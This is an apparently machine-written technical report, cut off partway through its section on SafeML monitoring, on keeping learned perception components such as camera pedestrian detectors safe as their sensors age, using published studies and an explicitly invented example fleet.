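# Assuring learned components under slow physical drift over a product lifetime

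## Slow physical drift and why it matters for learned components

Slow physical drift is a gradual change in the data a machine-learning model receives, or in what those data imply, as the product around the model ages, wears and passes through the seasons. It affects cars, industrial sensors, medical scanners and any other equipment that runs a trained model for years. *Safety Implications of Potential Advanced Driver Assistance Systems Sensor Degradation* (Stowe, Alcazar and colleagues, 2025), a study for the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), gives the average age of light vehicles on US roads, 12.1 years in 2021, as one reason for studying degraded sensors. Manufacturers mostly test a model before sale, on data from new hardware. Assurance under slow physical drift means showing that the model remains safe enough for the ten or fifteen years after that test.

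### Learned components and the data they receive

A learned component is a part of a product whose behaviour comes from a model trained on data. A pedestrian detector is the usual example. Nobody has managed to write rules that reliably pick out a person from the pixels of a camera image, so engineers adjust the parameters of a neural network until its outputs match the labels on many example images. Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues point out in *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* that a component built from examples has no full specification, and nobody can state exactly where its correct behaviour ends.

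Engineers therefore have to measure how well the component performs, and the measurement is an average over a particular dataset. Suppose a detector misses 1% of pedestrians by day and 6% at night. On a test set where one image in five was taken at night, it misses 0.8 × 1% + 0.2 × 6% = 2%. On a site where half the work happens at night, the same detector misses 3.5%, even though the model's parameters haven't changed. Let P_t(x, y) be the probability distribution of inputs x and correct answers y at time t. The error rate at time t is the average error over P_t, and for a fixed model it can change only if P_t does. Any difference between the data a model receives in use and the data it was trained and tested on is called a distribution shift.

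To see where the hardware comes in, write the sensor reading as

x = g(z, h)

where z is the scene and h is the state of the hardware: the clarity of the lens, the angle of the mount, the gain of the electronics. The scene changes from second to second and h over months and years. Dombrowski, Prenner and Kainz (2024), in *Bias Assessment and Data Drift Detection in Medical Image Analysis*, use a similar form for scanners, with the patient's true anatomy as z and a change of scanner as a change in the function itself. Ali, Bocharnikov and colleagues (2026), in *Correcting Sensor-Induced Distribution Drift with Wasserstein Adversarial Learning*, fill in g for particle detectors about as simply as possible. An aged cell reports A times the true energy, with A between 0 and 1, and a misaligned layer adds a constant offset to every position.

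*Source-Free Adaptation to Measurement Shift via Bottom-Up Feature Restoration* (2021) introduced the term "measurement shift" for this kind of change, a distribution shift that comes from the measuring system. According to the paper, restoring the old features is enough to restore performance, so the model need not learn new ones. That should hold while the signal still contains the necessary information, but not when, for example, a lens is scratched badly enough to erase a distant pedestrian.

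### Covariate, label and concept shift

Statisticians sort distribution shifts by which part of P(x, y) moves.

In a covariate shift, the distribution of inputs P(x) changes, while the relation P(y|x) between an input and its correct answer stays the same. For example, when a lens slowly hazes over, its images become softer, but the correct label for an image of a pedestrian is still "pedestrian". *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) lists blurring cameras and degrading sensor mounts among the causes of covariate shift.

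In label shift, the frequency of each label, P(y), changes, but each label still produces the same kind of input. *dashi* (Fernández-Narro, Ferri and colleagues, 2026) gives the seasonal incidence of disease as an example. Label shift also occurs in machine monitoring when the machines age and a larger share of the monitored bearings are faulty.

In a concept shift, P(y|x) changes while the inputs look the same. For example, a system might use a camera 1.5 metres above flat ground and judge a pedestrian's distance by how low their feet appear in the image. If the camera mount sags by half a degree, the image row that used to correspond to 20 metres now corresponds to 17.9. The images look almost the same, but a pedestrian whose feet appear at that row is about two metres closer than the system estimates.

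Real ageing does not fit neatly into these categories. Dombrowski and colleagues count a change in the measuring device as a kind of covariate shift, since it alters x. But with an aged cell like those Ali and colleagues model, at A = 0.8, a reading of 80, which once corresponded to an energy of 80, now corresponds to 100, and this is a change in P(y|x). The distinction matters in practice because a change in the inputs can show up in unlabelled data, whereas detecting a change in P(y|x) typically requires labelled data, as *A Framework for Evaluating and Benchmarking Concept Drift Detection Methods* (2026) notes. A team that treats all ageing as covariate shift, and so monitors only the inputs, will probably miss the sagging camera.

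### Four patterns over time

| Pattern | Form, with t in years | Physical example |
|---|---|---|
| Steady ageing | D₀ + k·t | A lens cover that hazes at a constant rate |
| Accelerating wear | D₀ + k·tⁿ, with n above 1 | A loose mount whose vibration loosens it further |
| Seasonal cycle | a·sin(2πt) | Low sun, rain and heavy clothing in winter |
| Sudden step | A jump on one date | A new windscreen or a replacement camera |

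*Meets Expectations*, by Borth, Tiemann and Barbini, gives the power law for wear, in which D₀ is the initial degradation, k a rate and n an exponent found by experiment. This kind of physical degradation never reverses without a repair. The first two rows of the table are hard to tell apart from early data. If a straight line and a curve with n = 2 show the same added wear after three years, their added wear differs by a factor of five after fifteen.

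Seasonal changes do reverse, which creates a different problem. Ferreira and colleagues mention a pedestrian detector trained in summer that then encounters people in winter clothes, a real change that will be gone by May. A monitor that only gives more weight to recent data has no record of last winter to compare with. According to *A Temporal Algebraic Framework for Data Stream Evaluation Under Delayed Labels* (2026), a returning condition enters this kind of weighted average just as a new one would. Seasons can also hide wear. Borth and colleagues describe a camera lens that degrades just as the weather turns favourable, so the detection rate does not fall.

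Step changes come from workshop repairs as often as from events on the road. Stowe and colleagues, drawing on guidance from the American Automobile Association, list windscreen replacement, suspension repair, wheel alignment and minor collisions as events that can disturb a sensor's aim and require recalibration. A step change may improve or worsen performance.

Researchers call ageing incremental drift, which *Concept Drift from a Causal Perspective* (2026) describes as a smooth change in the parameters of the process that generates the data. They usually reserve the term "gradual drift" for cases where two distinct regimes coexist for a while and the new one takes over. Both can occur in one fleet. If workshops replace an old camera model over two years, each vehicle changes abruptly, the fleet as a whole drifts gradually, and the lenses age incrementally throughout.

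Incremental drift is also the harder pattern to detect, because each intermediate stage may be too small to reach statistical significance, as *Learner-based Concept Drift Detection* (2026) observes. It also gets too little attention. *A Framework for Evaluating and Benchmarking Concept Drift Detection Methods* acknowledges that incremental drift is relevant but covers only abrupt and gradual drift, so a good score in that framework is weak evidence that a detector will catch ageing.

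### Why hardware self-tests miss it

A self-test is good at finding a sensor that has stopped working. It checks for lost power, a dead data link or a blocked view, and a worn sensor has none of these. Finer checks compare a reading with a physical model's prediction or with a second sensor, but they need a discrepancy large enough to stand out from the noise, and two cameras of the same age behind the same windscreen may well drift together. Stowe and colleagues note that a vehicle may give no warning when a sensor functions but has lost its calibration.

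Their own tests show that a warning can be a poor guide to performance. They put coated panels, which imitated road grime and bad repairs, in front of the radars of three production vehicles and drove towards a stationary dummy car. On Vehicle 1, several coatings disabled both the collision warning and the automatic braking. When the researchers repeated the test with the heaviest coating of steel-reinforced epoxy, an error message appeared only after about three runs, or fifteen minutes. Vehicle 2 never displayed a warning, and its braking worked under every coating. Vehicle 3 displayed warnings even though its braking worked. Three vehicles are a small sample, and the researchers applied each coating in one go, whereas real wear builds up over years, so a self-test would have no sudden change to detect.

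The model does not reveal the problem either. It returns an output for every image, good or bad, and Ferreira and colleagues warn that neural networks can give wrong outputs with high confidence. Fernández-Narro and colleagues use the term "silent failure" for predictions that continue without warning after the statistical assumptions behind them no longer hold. A scratched lens on a vehicle slightly lowers the detection rate and slightly delays each detection, which makes the vehicle less safe without causing any single event that would trigger an investigation. In *Machines that know they are aging*, Chin, Zhang and Venkateshkumar (2026) describe a similar decline in simulations of a marine vehicle, which performs well early in a long mission and then steadily worse as its battery and sensors wear, although no component ever fails. Their short comment gives no figures, so it illustrates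 the mechanism but does little to measure it.

A self-check on cameras has fallen short in real crashes, though ageing was not the cause. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) concerns Full Self-Driving, Tesla's camera-only driver assistance system, in an estimated 2.4 million vehicles. In the crashes that investigators reviewed, Tesla's software for detecting degraded camera performance either did not detect glare or airborne dust and mist, or alerted the driver only immediately before impact. The file lists nine incidents, one of them fatal, and by Tesla's analysis a later version of the software might have affected three of them. NHTSA upgraded the case to an engineering analysis in March 2026 and has since asked Tesla for more information about the software's design and testing. A lens that loses a little clarity each year gives this kind of software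 far less to detect than glare, which is strong and arrives within seconds.

### The safety case and the assumption at risk

Before releasing a safety-critical product, the manufacturer prepares a safety case, which is a structured argument, with evidence, that the product is acceptably safe for a stated use. A claim is a statement that the argument has to establish, for example that a detector misses no more than 4% of pedestrian encounters. Evidence for a claim can include test results, analyses and field records. Hodge and colleagues stress that such claims hold only for the stated operating conditions (the places, weather, speeds and other circumstances for which the product is approved), and that someone has to maintain the case for as long as the system operates.

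Using a test result from the year of release to support a claim about year twelve assumes that field data resemble test data. Hodge and colleagues call this the closed-world assumption. Dombrowski and colleagues write it as an equality between the training distribution and the distribution after deployment, and consider it implicit in all supervised learning. Slow physical drift moves the two distributions a little further apart each year, and the original test report does not reflect the change.

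Slow physical drift can affect a learned component without the product leaving its operating conditions. A vehicle with a worn lens still works on the same site, in the same weather and at the same speed, so a check on location or rainfall doesn't detect the wear. A filter that looks for strange individual images may also miss it, since each slightly hazy image is unremarkable on its own. For this reason, Dombrowski and colleagues separate the task of detecting outliers, which are individual inputs, from that of detecting drift, which is a property of the whole input stream.

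### The example fleet

All the worked calculations from here on use one invented fleet of vehicles that work on building sites and in quarries, each with a camera-based pedestrian detector. An encounter is an occasion when a person comes close enough that the vehicle must react, and a miss is an encounter in which the detector does not find the person in time. None of the numbers come from a real product.

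| Quantity | Invented value |
|---|---|
| Vehicles | 10,000 |
| Use | 500 hours a year for 15 years |
| Miss rate at release | 2% of encounters |
| Effect of wear | +0.25 percentage points a year |
| Effect of season | ±0.5 percentage points, highest in winter |
| Drift limit | 4% of encounters |
| Labelled field data | 2,000 encounters a quarter, across the fleet |

The drift limit is the worst field performance at which the safety case still holds. For a vehicle that enters service in mid-October, when the seasonal effect is zero, the miss rate in per cent after t years is

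m(t) = 2 + 0.25·t + 0.5·sin(2πt)

Wear alone brings the rate to 4% after eight years and 5.75% by year fifteen. With seasonal variation included, the rate first crosses the limit in the vehicle's seventh winter, a little over six years after release. In the tenth summer, it is briefly back below the limit at about 3.9%.

Seasonal change also hides the lens wear in the short run. Between the first midwinter and the following midsummer, the miss rate falls from 2.56% to 1.69% even though the lens has become worse. Labels don't reveal the wear quickly either, because one quarter of wear adds about one miss to the 40 expected in 2,000 encounters, while chance typically moves that count by six.

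The following sections describe the manufacturer's work on such a fleet in order. Before release, the manufacturer has to find out how the cameras will age and set limits. Once the vehicles are in use, it chooses what to measure when few labels are available, looks for a slow trend without constant false alarms, and separates the effects of wear from those of seasons, use and repairs. It then picks a correction, decides when retraining is due, tests and releases the new model for vehicles of different ages, and renews the safety case. Standards and laws set requirements for much of this work, and the evidence is much firmer for some steps than for others.

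## Finding out how the product will age and setting limits before release

The manufacturer of the example fleet writes its safety case before any vehicle of that model is ten years old, so the wear figure of 0.25 percentage points a year must be a forecast. It depends on how fast the hardware deteriorates and how much a given amount of deterioration raises the miss rate. Let D(t) be the damage after t years and M(D) the miss rate at damage D. Ignoring seasonal effects, the predicted miss rate after t years is M(D(t)). Published studies mostly measure only one of these functions, so few of their results give the miss rate at a given age.

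### Listing what will age

Engineers usually start with a failure mode and effects analysis, in which they list how each part of a product can deteriorate and how that would affect the rest of the system. Fleck, May and colleagues (2021), in *Data driven degradation of automotive sensors and effect analysis*, applied this method to cameras, radars and lidars (sensors that measure distance with laser pulses). They argue that the usual sensor stress tests are not enough, because each vehicle has its own history of exposure and several kinds of damage can add up. They also point to the effect of sensor degradation on AI processing as a gap in current validation.

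In *Failure Mode Investigation to Enable LiDAR Health Monitoring for Automotive Application*, Chang, Jafarzadeh and colleagues examined the lidar at General Motors and classified each failure as slow or sudden. Only the slow failures are relevant to physical drift.

| Lidar part | Change over the years | Effect on the data |
|---|---|---|
| Laser | Turns less of its power into light | Shorter detection distance |
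| Photodetector | Loses gain and becomes noisier | Missed objects, false detections |
| Chips | Timing drifts apart | Dropped frames |
| Scanning mechanism | Friction grows | Lower frame rate, narrower view |
| Lenses and mirrors | Vibration misaligns them | Unscanned areas, weaker returns |
| Heat path | Thermal paste degrades | Dimmer laser, noisier detector |
| Housing seals | Gaskets let in dust and moisture | Scattered light, corrosion |

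Some of the listed faults make others worse. For instance, a failing heat path makes an aging laser even dimmer. According to Chang and colleagues, a dealership can clean the sensor window or tighten a loose bracket, but it will probably have to replace the whole sensor to fix anything inside the housing.

In *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles*, Possenti, Cianca and colleagues (2026) offer one checklist for cameras, lidars and radars, which suits a product with several sensor types. It groups faults by origin: hardware, environment, calibration, software, and combinations of these. They found comparatively little research on radar faults. They also found that public driving datasets cover bad weather far better than worn hardware, so a team that relies on these datasets would have to produce most of its ageing data itself.

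### Compressing years into months

Heat is a common way to speed up ageing. The materials in a sensor expand by different amounts, so every swing between hot and cold strains the joints between them. The Coffin-Manson model gives the number of swings N that a part survives as a power of their size,

N ∝ ΔT^(−c)

where ΔT is the temperature swing and c an exponent that depends on the material. Suppose a sensor goes through a 30 °C swing every day in use and a 95 °C swing in a test chamber. One test cycle then does the damage of (95/30)^c days. With c = 2.5 that is about 18 days, and fifteen years of use fit into some 307 cycles. With c = 2 it is only ten days, and the same life takes 546 cycles. An error in the exponent carries straight over into the forecast.

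*Accelerated Real-Life (ARL) Testing and Characterization of Automotive LiDAR Sensors* (Kettelgerdes, Hillmann and colleagues, 2023) describes a test bench with the same 95 °C swing, from −10 to 85 °C and back in six hours. At that pace, the two estimates above come to 77 and 137 days of continuous testing. Three short-range lidars run on a heated and cooled plate. At every 5 °C step, a turntable sweeps them past calibration targets and three strips that reflect 18%, 50% and 80% of the light. The recordings show how the laser beam's profile, the calibration parameters, the number of dead pixels, the noise and the distance accuracy change from cycle to cycle. The bench also logs internal temperatures, voltages and currents, because a vehicle in the field can measure these easily and they might correlate with the optical damage.

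The paper describes the bench and leaves the ageing results to later work. According to the paper, such results are scarce because manufacturers treat degradation data as sensitive, lidars are expensive to wear out on purpose, and researchers have not agreed on a procedure for ageing them.

More is known about cameras. *Evaluating optical performance degradation of automotive cameras under accelerated aging* (Pandey, 2026) reports on six series-production cameras after 2,000 thermal cycles, equivalent to 80% of their lifetime under the Coffin-Manson model. Sharpness rose during the first 250 cycles, levelled off and then declined slowly. At the end, every camera kept more than half the contrast in a fine pattern of 60 line pairs per millimetre. The best focus had moved from near the focal point of red light towards that of blue, which suggests that the image sensor had shifted forward.

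On this scale, 250 cycles are a tenth of the lifetime, or eighteen months out of fifteen years. Because of the early improvement, a manufacturer that extrapolated from its first year of field data might wrongly conclude that its cameras get better with age.

*Development of a method to predict image sensor remaining useful lifetime* (Alfuqara, 2024), a master's thesis at the German research organisation Fraunhofer, found even less damage. Alfuqara exposed one model of image sensor to repeated thermal shocks and tracked detection confidence, image quality and dead pixels. Performance changed too little to show a trend that could predict remaining life, and the effect was minor compared with that of heavy rain or fog.

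These two results are reassuring about heat damage inside the camera, but they provide little evidence about how grit, wipers and stones wear down the lens cover or windscreen. For a fleet that works in quarries, this abrasion may well matter more than heat, and a thermal chamber does not reproduce it. The manufacturer would need a separate abrasion test, or worn parts from older vehicles on similar sites.

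Engineers also have to distinguish the effects of current temperature from those of ageing. In *Evaluation of thermally induced change in sharpness of automotive cameras*, Pandey, Unruh and colleagues (2023) heated ten lenses from room temperature to 85 °C and found that a standard sharpness measure changed by about 10%. In *Optical Performance of ADAS Camera under Thermal-Induced Structural Deformation of Windshield*, Patke and Loya simulated a windscreen that warps in the heat and found significant changes in image quality. Someone who tests a new camera on a cool morning and an old one on a hot afternoon may well mistake a temperature effect for ageing. Comparing readings at the same temperature, as the lidar bench allows, avoids this.

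### Simulating the damage

A team can also degrade recorded data directly instead of waiting for sensors to age. Possenti and colleagues have released software that adds faults to recorded images and scans, and labels every affected frame. It covers 41 kinds of fault for cameras, 27 for lidars and 26 for radars, each at four severity levels. *Estimating the effect of age-induced defocus on object detection performance* (Pandey, Kühn and colleagues, 2025) compares how the loss of focus that ageing or heat can cause affects several pre-trained detectors.

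The effect of wear is easier to detect by replaying old recordings than by waiting for field data. Instead of looking for the effect of one quarter's wear, the example fleet's engineers can test year-ten wear, which adds 2.5 percentage points. With 10,000 recorded encounters, chance moves a measured rate of 4.5% by only about 0.2 points. However, the simulated damage may not be realistic. The software imitates symptoms, and engineers can't assign an age in years to "severity level three" until they match it to a worn part.

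### What the NHTSA study measured

Stowe and colleagues instead used physical damage, on coated panels. Before the vehicle tests, they tested the coatings in static trials with a traffic cone, a pedestrian, a speed sign and a car at 20, 40 and 60 metres, and kept the treatments with a strong and distinctive effect. For cameras and lidars, these were sandblasting (to imitate scratches and pitting), silicone sealant (to imitate tree sap), shellac, tint and a residue from plastic fumes. For radars, they were epoxy, steel-reinforced epoxy, blacktop sealant, spruce needles, and body filler with metal mesh. Each treatment had a low, medium and high version, which for sandblasting meant one, five and ten passes.

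For the moving tests, the team mounted two cameras, four lidars and four radars on the roof of a car. One of the radars supplied two data sets. The driver either closed in on another car and fell back, or weaved towards it while it stood still. Satellite positioning on both cars recorded their actual locations.

The lidars lost the most in the strongest cases. At about 13 metres, a 128-beam lidar received 2,050 points from the target car through clean air and 62 through the heaviest sandblasting. A solid-state lidar dropped from 495 points to 172 behind the lightest tint. With sealant, the same lidar received 428, 454 and 303 points at the low, medium and high levels, so more damage did not always mean fewer points. The readings also varied a good deal from run to run. The study's two clean readings for this lidar at about 13 metres, 666 and 495 points, differ by more than the effect of light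 sealant.

The results came from only one of the cameras, since processing the other's raw video was outside the project's scope. Most treatments did not change the camera's maximum detection distance, but shellac did. With shellac, the camera failed to identify the car at any of the three levels in three of the four driving tests.

In several cases, damage seemed to help. On the short-range 24 GHz radar, the heaviest body filler produced more detections of the car in one test than the lighter versions, and the average position error fell as the filler got heavier. In another test, a light layer of spruce needles raised the average echo strength from about −6 to +8 decibels relative to one square metre, a factor of 25. Stowe and colleagues suspect that a coating filters out weak echoes and leaves only the strong ones from the car itself. Sealant can also act as a lens and concentrate the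 signal.

These apparent gains may mean very little. The scene contained one large metal car and hardly anything else. On a building site, the weak echoes that a coating removes could be the ones from a person. The average strength of the remaining echoes rises when the faintest disappear, so a manufacturer that tracks only that average could record an improvement while its sensor stops detecting people.

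In the whole-vehicle tests of collision warning and automatic braking, the researchers left the camera clear and drove at 25 mph. Only Vehicle 1 lost the two features, with six of the fourteen coatings tried on it:

| Coating on the radar of Vehicle 1 | Low | Medium | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoxy | Worked | Worked | Worked |
| Blacktop sealant | Worked | Failed | Failed |
| Steel-reinforced epoxy | Failed | Failed | Not run |
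| Body filler with mesh | Worked | Worked | Failed |
| Spruce needles | Worked | Worked | Failed |

Such failures would have been hard to predict from the position errors in the roof-rack tests. Adaptive cruise control, which follows a moving car and has more time to detect it, kept working on all three vehicles under every coating.

Lane detection was affected more widely. On Vehicle 1, tint, sealant and shellac greatly reduced detection of both lane lines, although even with nothing in front of the camera, the car missed the dashed left line about 60% of the time. Vehicle 3 performed better, with its worst results under heavy sandblasting and under light and medium shellac. The heaviest shellac caused fewer errors, perhaps because it contained fewer air bubbles. The researchers made only one run per condition, so small differences between levels mean little.

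In interviews, several manufacturers said they disable a feature when a health check finds degraded performance. Vehicle 1 did this with collision warning, automatic braking and adaptive cruise control when its belated error message appeared. The features returned once the researchers had removed the panel and restarted the car. Disabling a feature prevents wrong outputs but also removes its protection. A safety case that relies on automatic braking therefore needs a limit on how often ageing may disable it, as well as a limit on misses.

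The study is much more informative about sensors than about perception models. The researchers dropped the pedestrian after the static tests because its faint lidar return would have complicated the comparison. For sensors that output raw points, they used satellite positioning to pick out the points that belonged to the car, but no detector gets that help on the road. Severity is measured in coats and passes, and nobody knows how many years of driving equal five passes of sandblasting. The study is good evidence that the same damage can be harmless on one vehicle and disabling on another, but a manufacturer cannot get a miss rate or a date from it and has to run its own model on its own damaged data.

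### Sensitivity times speed

*Jacobian-Velocity Bounds for Deployment Risk Under Covariate Drift* (Landers, 2026) examines how drift affects a model whose parameters stay fixed after release. Let X_t be the input at time t, Ẋ_t its velocity (the direction and speed in which drift moves it), and J(x) the Jacobian of the model's score, which gives the change in the score for a small change in each input value. The product J(X_t)Ẋ_t is the rate at which drift moves the score. A small input change can therefore do real damage in a direction where the score is steep, even if a large change in a flat direction would be harmless.

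Let r(t) be the expected loss at time t. Under the paper's assumptions,

|r′(t)| ≤ β · E‖J(X_t)Ẋ_t‖

where β caps the change in loss per unit change in score. Adding this up over time gives a bound on the growth of error since release:

|r(t) − r(0)| ≤ β · ∫₀ᵗ E‖J(X_s)Ẋ_s‖ ds

The paper's main theorem squares the same quantity to bound the variance of r over a period of length T:

Var(r) ≤ (β²T/π²) · ∫₀ᵀ E‖J(X_t)Ẋ_t‖² dt

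The growth bound is more useful than the variance for a safety case. The variance is zero for a model that is equally bad every day, and it does not distinguish rising error from falling error.

In the example fleet, suppose that haze on the lens covers grows by 0.4 points a year and that each point adds at most 0.625 percentage points to the miss rate. The miss rate then rises by at most 0.25 percentage points a year, the figure used earlier, or 3.75 over fifteen years. Halving either the haze growth or the sensitivity to haze halves this limit. A team can measure the sensitivity without computing gradients by replaying the same recorded scenes at two neighbouring levels of haze and comparing the miss rates.

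The bound depends on three assumptions. First, the inputs must move along a continuous path with limited speed. A live video stream jumps from scene to scene, so for a camera the path must be a fixed set of scenes viewed through a slowly ageing lens, and replacing the windscreen makes that path discontinuous. Second, the expected loss must vary smoothly enough along the path for the chain rule to hold. A miss is a yes-or-no event that flips when the score crosses a threshold, so strictly the result applies to a smooth loss and only indirectly to a miss rate. Third, any change in the loss must come from a change in the model's score.

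The last assumption is the most fragile. Even a model whose score stays constant can get worse if the inputs drift to a region where the correct answers are different. Landers adds a remainder term to account for this. Smoothing the model does not generally reduce that term. In a simulation designed to show this effect, the simple bound failed in all 400 runs, while the bound with the remainder held in all of them. The theory does not cover concept shift, including the sagging camera mount.

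Landers tested the theory on synthetic data, a gas-sensor array, air-quality measurements and a city's electricity load, but not on images or vision models. Landers also tested a training method that penalises sensitivity along the expected direction of drift. With a direction estimated before deployment, the method lowered the average error on the air-quality data in seven of ten training runs, but lowered the variance in only four. On the electricity data, a random direction did about as well as the estimated one. No one has yet shown how tight the bound is for image models, so for a pedestrian detector it is best used as a guide to what to measure.

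### Deriving the drift limit

The drift limit has to come from the harm that the safety case can tolerate. Let R be the tolerable rate of serious injuries per vehicle-hour, E the number of encounters per hour and p the probability that a miss ends in a serious injury. The highest acceptable miss rate is

L = R / (E · p)

If vehicles in the example fleet have one encounter an hour, one in 100,000 misses causes a serious injury, and the tolerable rate is four serious injuries per ten million hours, then L = 4%. The 10,000 vehicles together work five million hours a year, so the limit corresponds to two serious injuries a year, compared with one at the release miss rate of 2%.

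Of these numbers, p is the hardest to estimate, because it depends on how often the operator or the pedestrian averts the accident after a miss. It probably also varies over the year. The operator also sees less in winter, so a miss may be more dangerous in the months when misses are most common. A careful manufacturer would use the winter value of p, even though this gives a lower limit.

The limit also has to be set well before any point where performance collapses. *A Sensor-Aware Phenomenological Framework for Lidar Degradation Simulation and SLAM Robustness Evaluation* (2025) tests methods that locate a vehicle from lidar scans under simulated damage. Two of them kept good median accuracy, but once more than about 35% of the lidar points were missing, they occasionally put the vehicle 4 to 7 metres from its true position. A straight line through the results at light damage would not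 have predicted these errors. The fleet's manufacturer should therefore test its detector well beyond the damage it expects at year fifteen, and look at the worst cases as well as the average.

The 4% limit could still be applied either to every season or to the yearly average, and the choice changes when the rate reaches the limit by about two years. The rate first exceeds 4% in winter, after 6.2 years, and stays above it from around 20 December until the middle of February. The yearly average reaches 4% at eight years, but an average calculated over the previous twelve months reaches it only at 8.5 years. From about 9.8 years on, the rate is above the limit in every season, and it peaks at 6.1% in the fifteenth winter.

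The claim in the safety case is that the detector misses no more than 4% of encounters. A low miss rate in July does not protect a person on the site in January, so it is safer to apply the limit to each season separately. On that basis, the evidence stops supporting the claim with almost nine of the fifteen years left. Because a correction takes time to reach every vehicle, work on it has to start at some miss rate below 4%.

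These dates are too uncertain to justify the decimal places. The first crossing comes at 5.2 years if wear is 20% faster than forecast, and at 8.1 years if it is 20% slower. The date shifts in steps of about a year because the rate peaks only once a year, in winter. Vehicles on dusty sites that wear twice as fast as the average cross the limit in their fourth winter, while the fleet average is still within it.

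### Design measures that buy time

Before release, the manufacturer can still change the product so that it ages more slowly or tolerates ageing better. The table shows how some of these changes would affect the example fleet.

| Case | First winter crossing | Yearly average reaches 4% |
|---|---|---|
| No measure | 6.2 years | 8 years |
| Training halves the effect of wear | 12.2 years | 16 years |
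| New camera every six years | None; peak 3.8% | Never |
| Both, with one new camera at 7.5 years | None; peak 3.4% | Never |

Training on simulated ageing adds damaged copies of images to the training data, so that the detector learns to find people through haze or blur. It costs nothing per vehicle and works from the first day, but the simulated damage has to resemble the real thing. In Landers's synthetic experiments, when the training penalty pointed 20 degrees away from the true drift, the variance of the loss was 1.4 times as high as with the right direction. When it pointed at a right angle to the drift, the variance was about 30 times as high. Making a model less sensitive in every direction avoids having to guess the direction of drift but can reduce accuracy, as it did on the gas-sensor data.

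A second option is to give the model the sensor's age or temperature as an input. Temperature works well because the sensor can measure it and engineers can record the whole range before release. Age is a poor substitute for wear, since one vehicle may have worked in a quarry while another of the same age stayed in a garage. An estimate of the camera's actual condition would be better. Pandey trained a model that predicted a camera's age in thermal cycles from its sharpness curve, with an average error of 126 cycles, or about nine months of a fifteen-year life. With only six cameras, though, it is hard to know how well the model would work on other units. The detector would also need training images for every condition it might receive as input, so this option depends on simulated or accelerated ageing too.

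If the camera can always see an unchanging built-in reference target, such as a printed mark at the edge of its view, any change in the target's image comes from the hardware and not from the scene. The lidar bench's reflecting strips serve the same purpose in the laboratory. *Towards Objective Lifecycle Validation of Automotive Cameras* (2024) proposes tracking a camera's ageing over the vehicle's whole life with image-quality metrics, and a fixed target would make such metrics easier to compare between years. However, a target doesn't improve the detector. It can also fade or get dirty, and a mark half a metre from the lens is little help in checking focus at 30 metres.

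Scheduled replacement is the most predictable measure and the most expensive. Replacing each camera in years six and twelve keeps the fleet below 4% throughout, but requires 20,000 cameras and as many recalibrations. The calculation assumes all the wear is in the camera. If 0.1 of the 0.25 points a year comes from parts that stay in place, such as the windscreen, the fleet crosses the limit in its eleventh winter despite the first replacement. Combining better training with one replacement would require half as many cameras.

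Replacing parts by condition can be cheaper than replacing them by date. The patent application *PREDICTIVE MAINTENANCE LIDAR* (2024) describes a lidar that estimates its remaining lifetime from data about the ageing of its components. For this to work, the manufacturer has to define an end-of-life condition, a measurable state of the hardware at which a part must be replaced or the product withdrawn. In the example fleet, the miss rate at release is two percentage points below the limit. The seasonal peak uses half a point of that margin, which leaves 1.5 points for wear. At 0.625 points of misses per point of haze, the end-of-life condition is 2.4 points of haze, which an average lens reaches in six years and a lens in a dusty quarry reaches in three.

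## Choosing what to measure in the field when true labels are scarce

The six-year life of an average lens in the example fleet is a forecast, so once the vehicles are in service, the manufacturer has to check whether real lenses age at that rate and how their ageing affects the miss rate. A vehicle cannot measure its own miss rate, because its log doesn't record the people its detector misses. The correct answer, or true label, has to come from another source, usually a human who reviews the recording. At one encounter per vehicle-hour, labelling 2,000 encounters a quarter covers about one in 625. Signals that are easier to collect can partly make up for the missing labels.

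| Signal | What it reveals | Main cost | How it misleads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware health readings | Failing electronics, heat damage | Almost none | A scratched lens leaves voltages normal |
| Fixed reference target | Haze, blur and misalignment, whatever the scene | A part in every vehicle | The target fades or gets dirty |
| Input statistics | Changes in the overall look of the images | A few kilobytes an hour | Seasons and new sites also change them |
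| Model confidence | A growing share of doubtful outputs | Almost none | The model can be confidently wrong |
| Disagreement between sensors | People whom only one sensor found | A second sensor and matching software | Both sensors miss the same people |
| Hindsight labels | Late detections | A short memory on the vehicle | People never detected leave no trace |
| Human-labelled sample | The miss rate itself | Uploads and working hours | Chance and biased selection |

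Health readings and reference targets do not involve the detector, so the manufacturer must use its damage tests from before release to convert them into a miss rate. Any error in those tests carries over into the miss rate.

### Comparing inputs with a frozen reference

A frozen reference is a baseline recorded at release and never updated. Engineers compare field data with it by choosing a measurable quantity, such as image contrast, and calculating how far its distribution has moved. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance is the largest difference between the two datasets in the share of images below any given contrast. The Wasserstein distance is the area between the two cumulative distribution curves. For two samples of equal size, engineers can calculate it by sorting both, pairing the values in order and averaging the absolute differences.

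Suppose that five images had these contrasts at release, on a scale from 0 to 100, and that two vehicles later record the same scenes:

| | Contrasts | Wasserstein | Kolmogorov–Smirnov |
|---|---|---|---|
| At release | 30, 40, 50, 60, 70 | – | – |
| Vehicle A | 26, 36, 46, 56, 66 | 4 | 0.2 |
| Vehicle B | 10, 40, 50, 60, 70 | 4 | 0.2 |

Every image from vehicle A has lost 4 points of contrast. On vehicle B, one image in five has lost 20 points and the rest have lost none, so the average loss is also 4. In one of their examples, Borth and colleagues assume a detector that typically works once contrast reaches 20. By that rule, vehicle A detects people as well as before, and vehicle B fails on one image in five. No threshold on either distance could distinguish the vehicles, even with thousands of images in the same proportions.

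Inputs can shift without harming performance. Ferreira and colleagues note that some unusual inputs are harmless and some familiar ones are dangerous, and they would judge a monitor by how well it catches wrong outputs. Kivimäki, Nurminen and colleagues (2025) point out in *Confidence-based Estimators for Predictive Performance in Model Monitoring* that a team may pay for retraining it does not need if it treats every shift as a loss of performance.

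The more dangerous error is to miss a real decline because the statistic being monitored barely changes. Blur averages each pixel with its neighbours, so it hardly changes an image's mean brightness, but it can make a distant pedestrian disappear from the image. The sagging camera mount barely changes the colour histogram either. Encounters with pedestrians are also rare, so a statistic taken over all frames mostly describes gravel and sky. At 30 frames a second, a vehicle records 108,000 frames an hour, and a five-second encounter fills 150 of them, or 0.14%.

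### SafeML on driving data

The SafeML method uses such distances to monitor classifiers. During training, it stores the cumulative distribution of every input feature for each class. In use, it collects a batch of inputs, groups them by predicted class and measures their distance from the stored distributions. If the distance is small, the system continues. If it is slightly too large, the system gathers more data, and if it is far too large, a human operator can take over.

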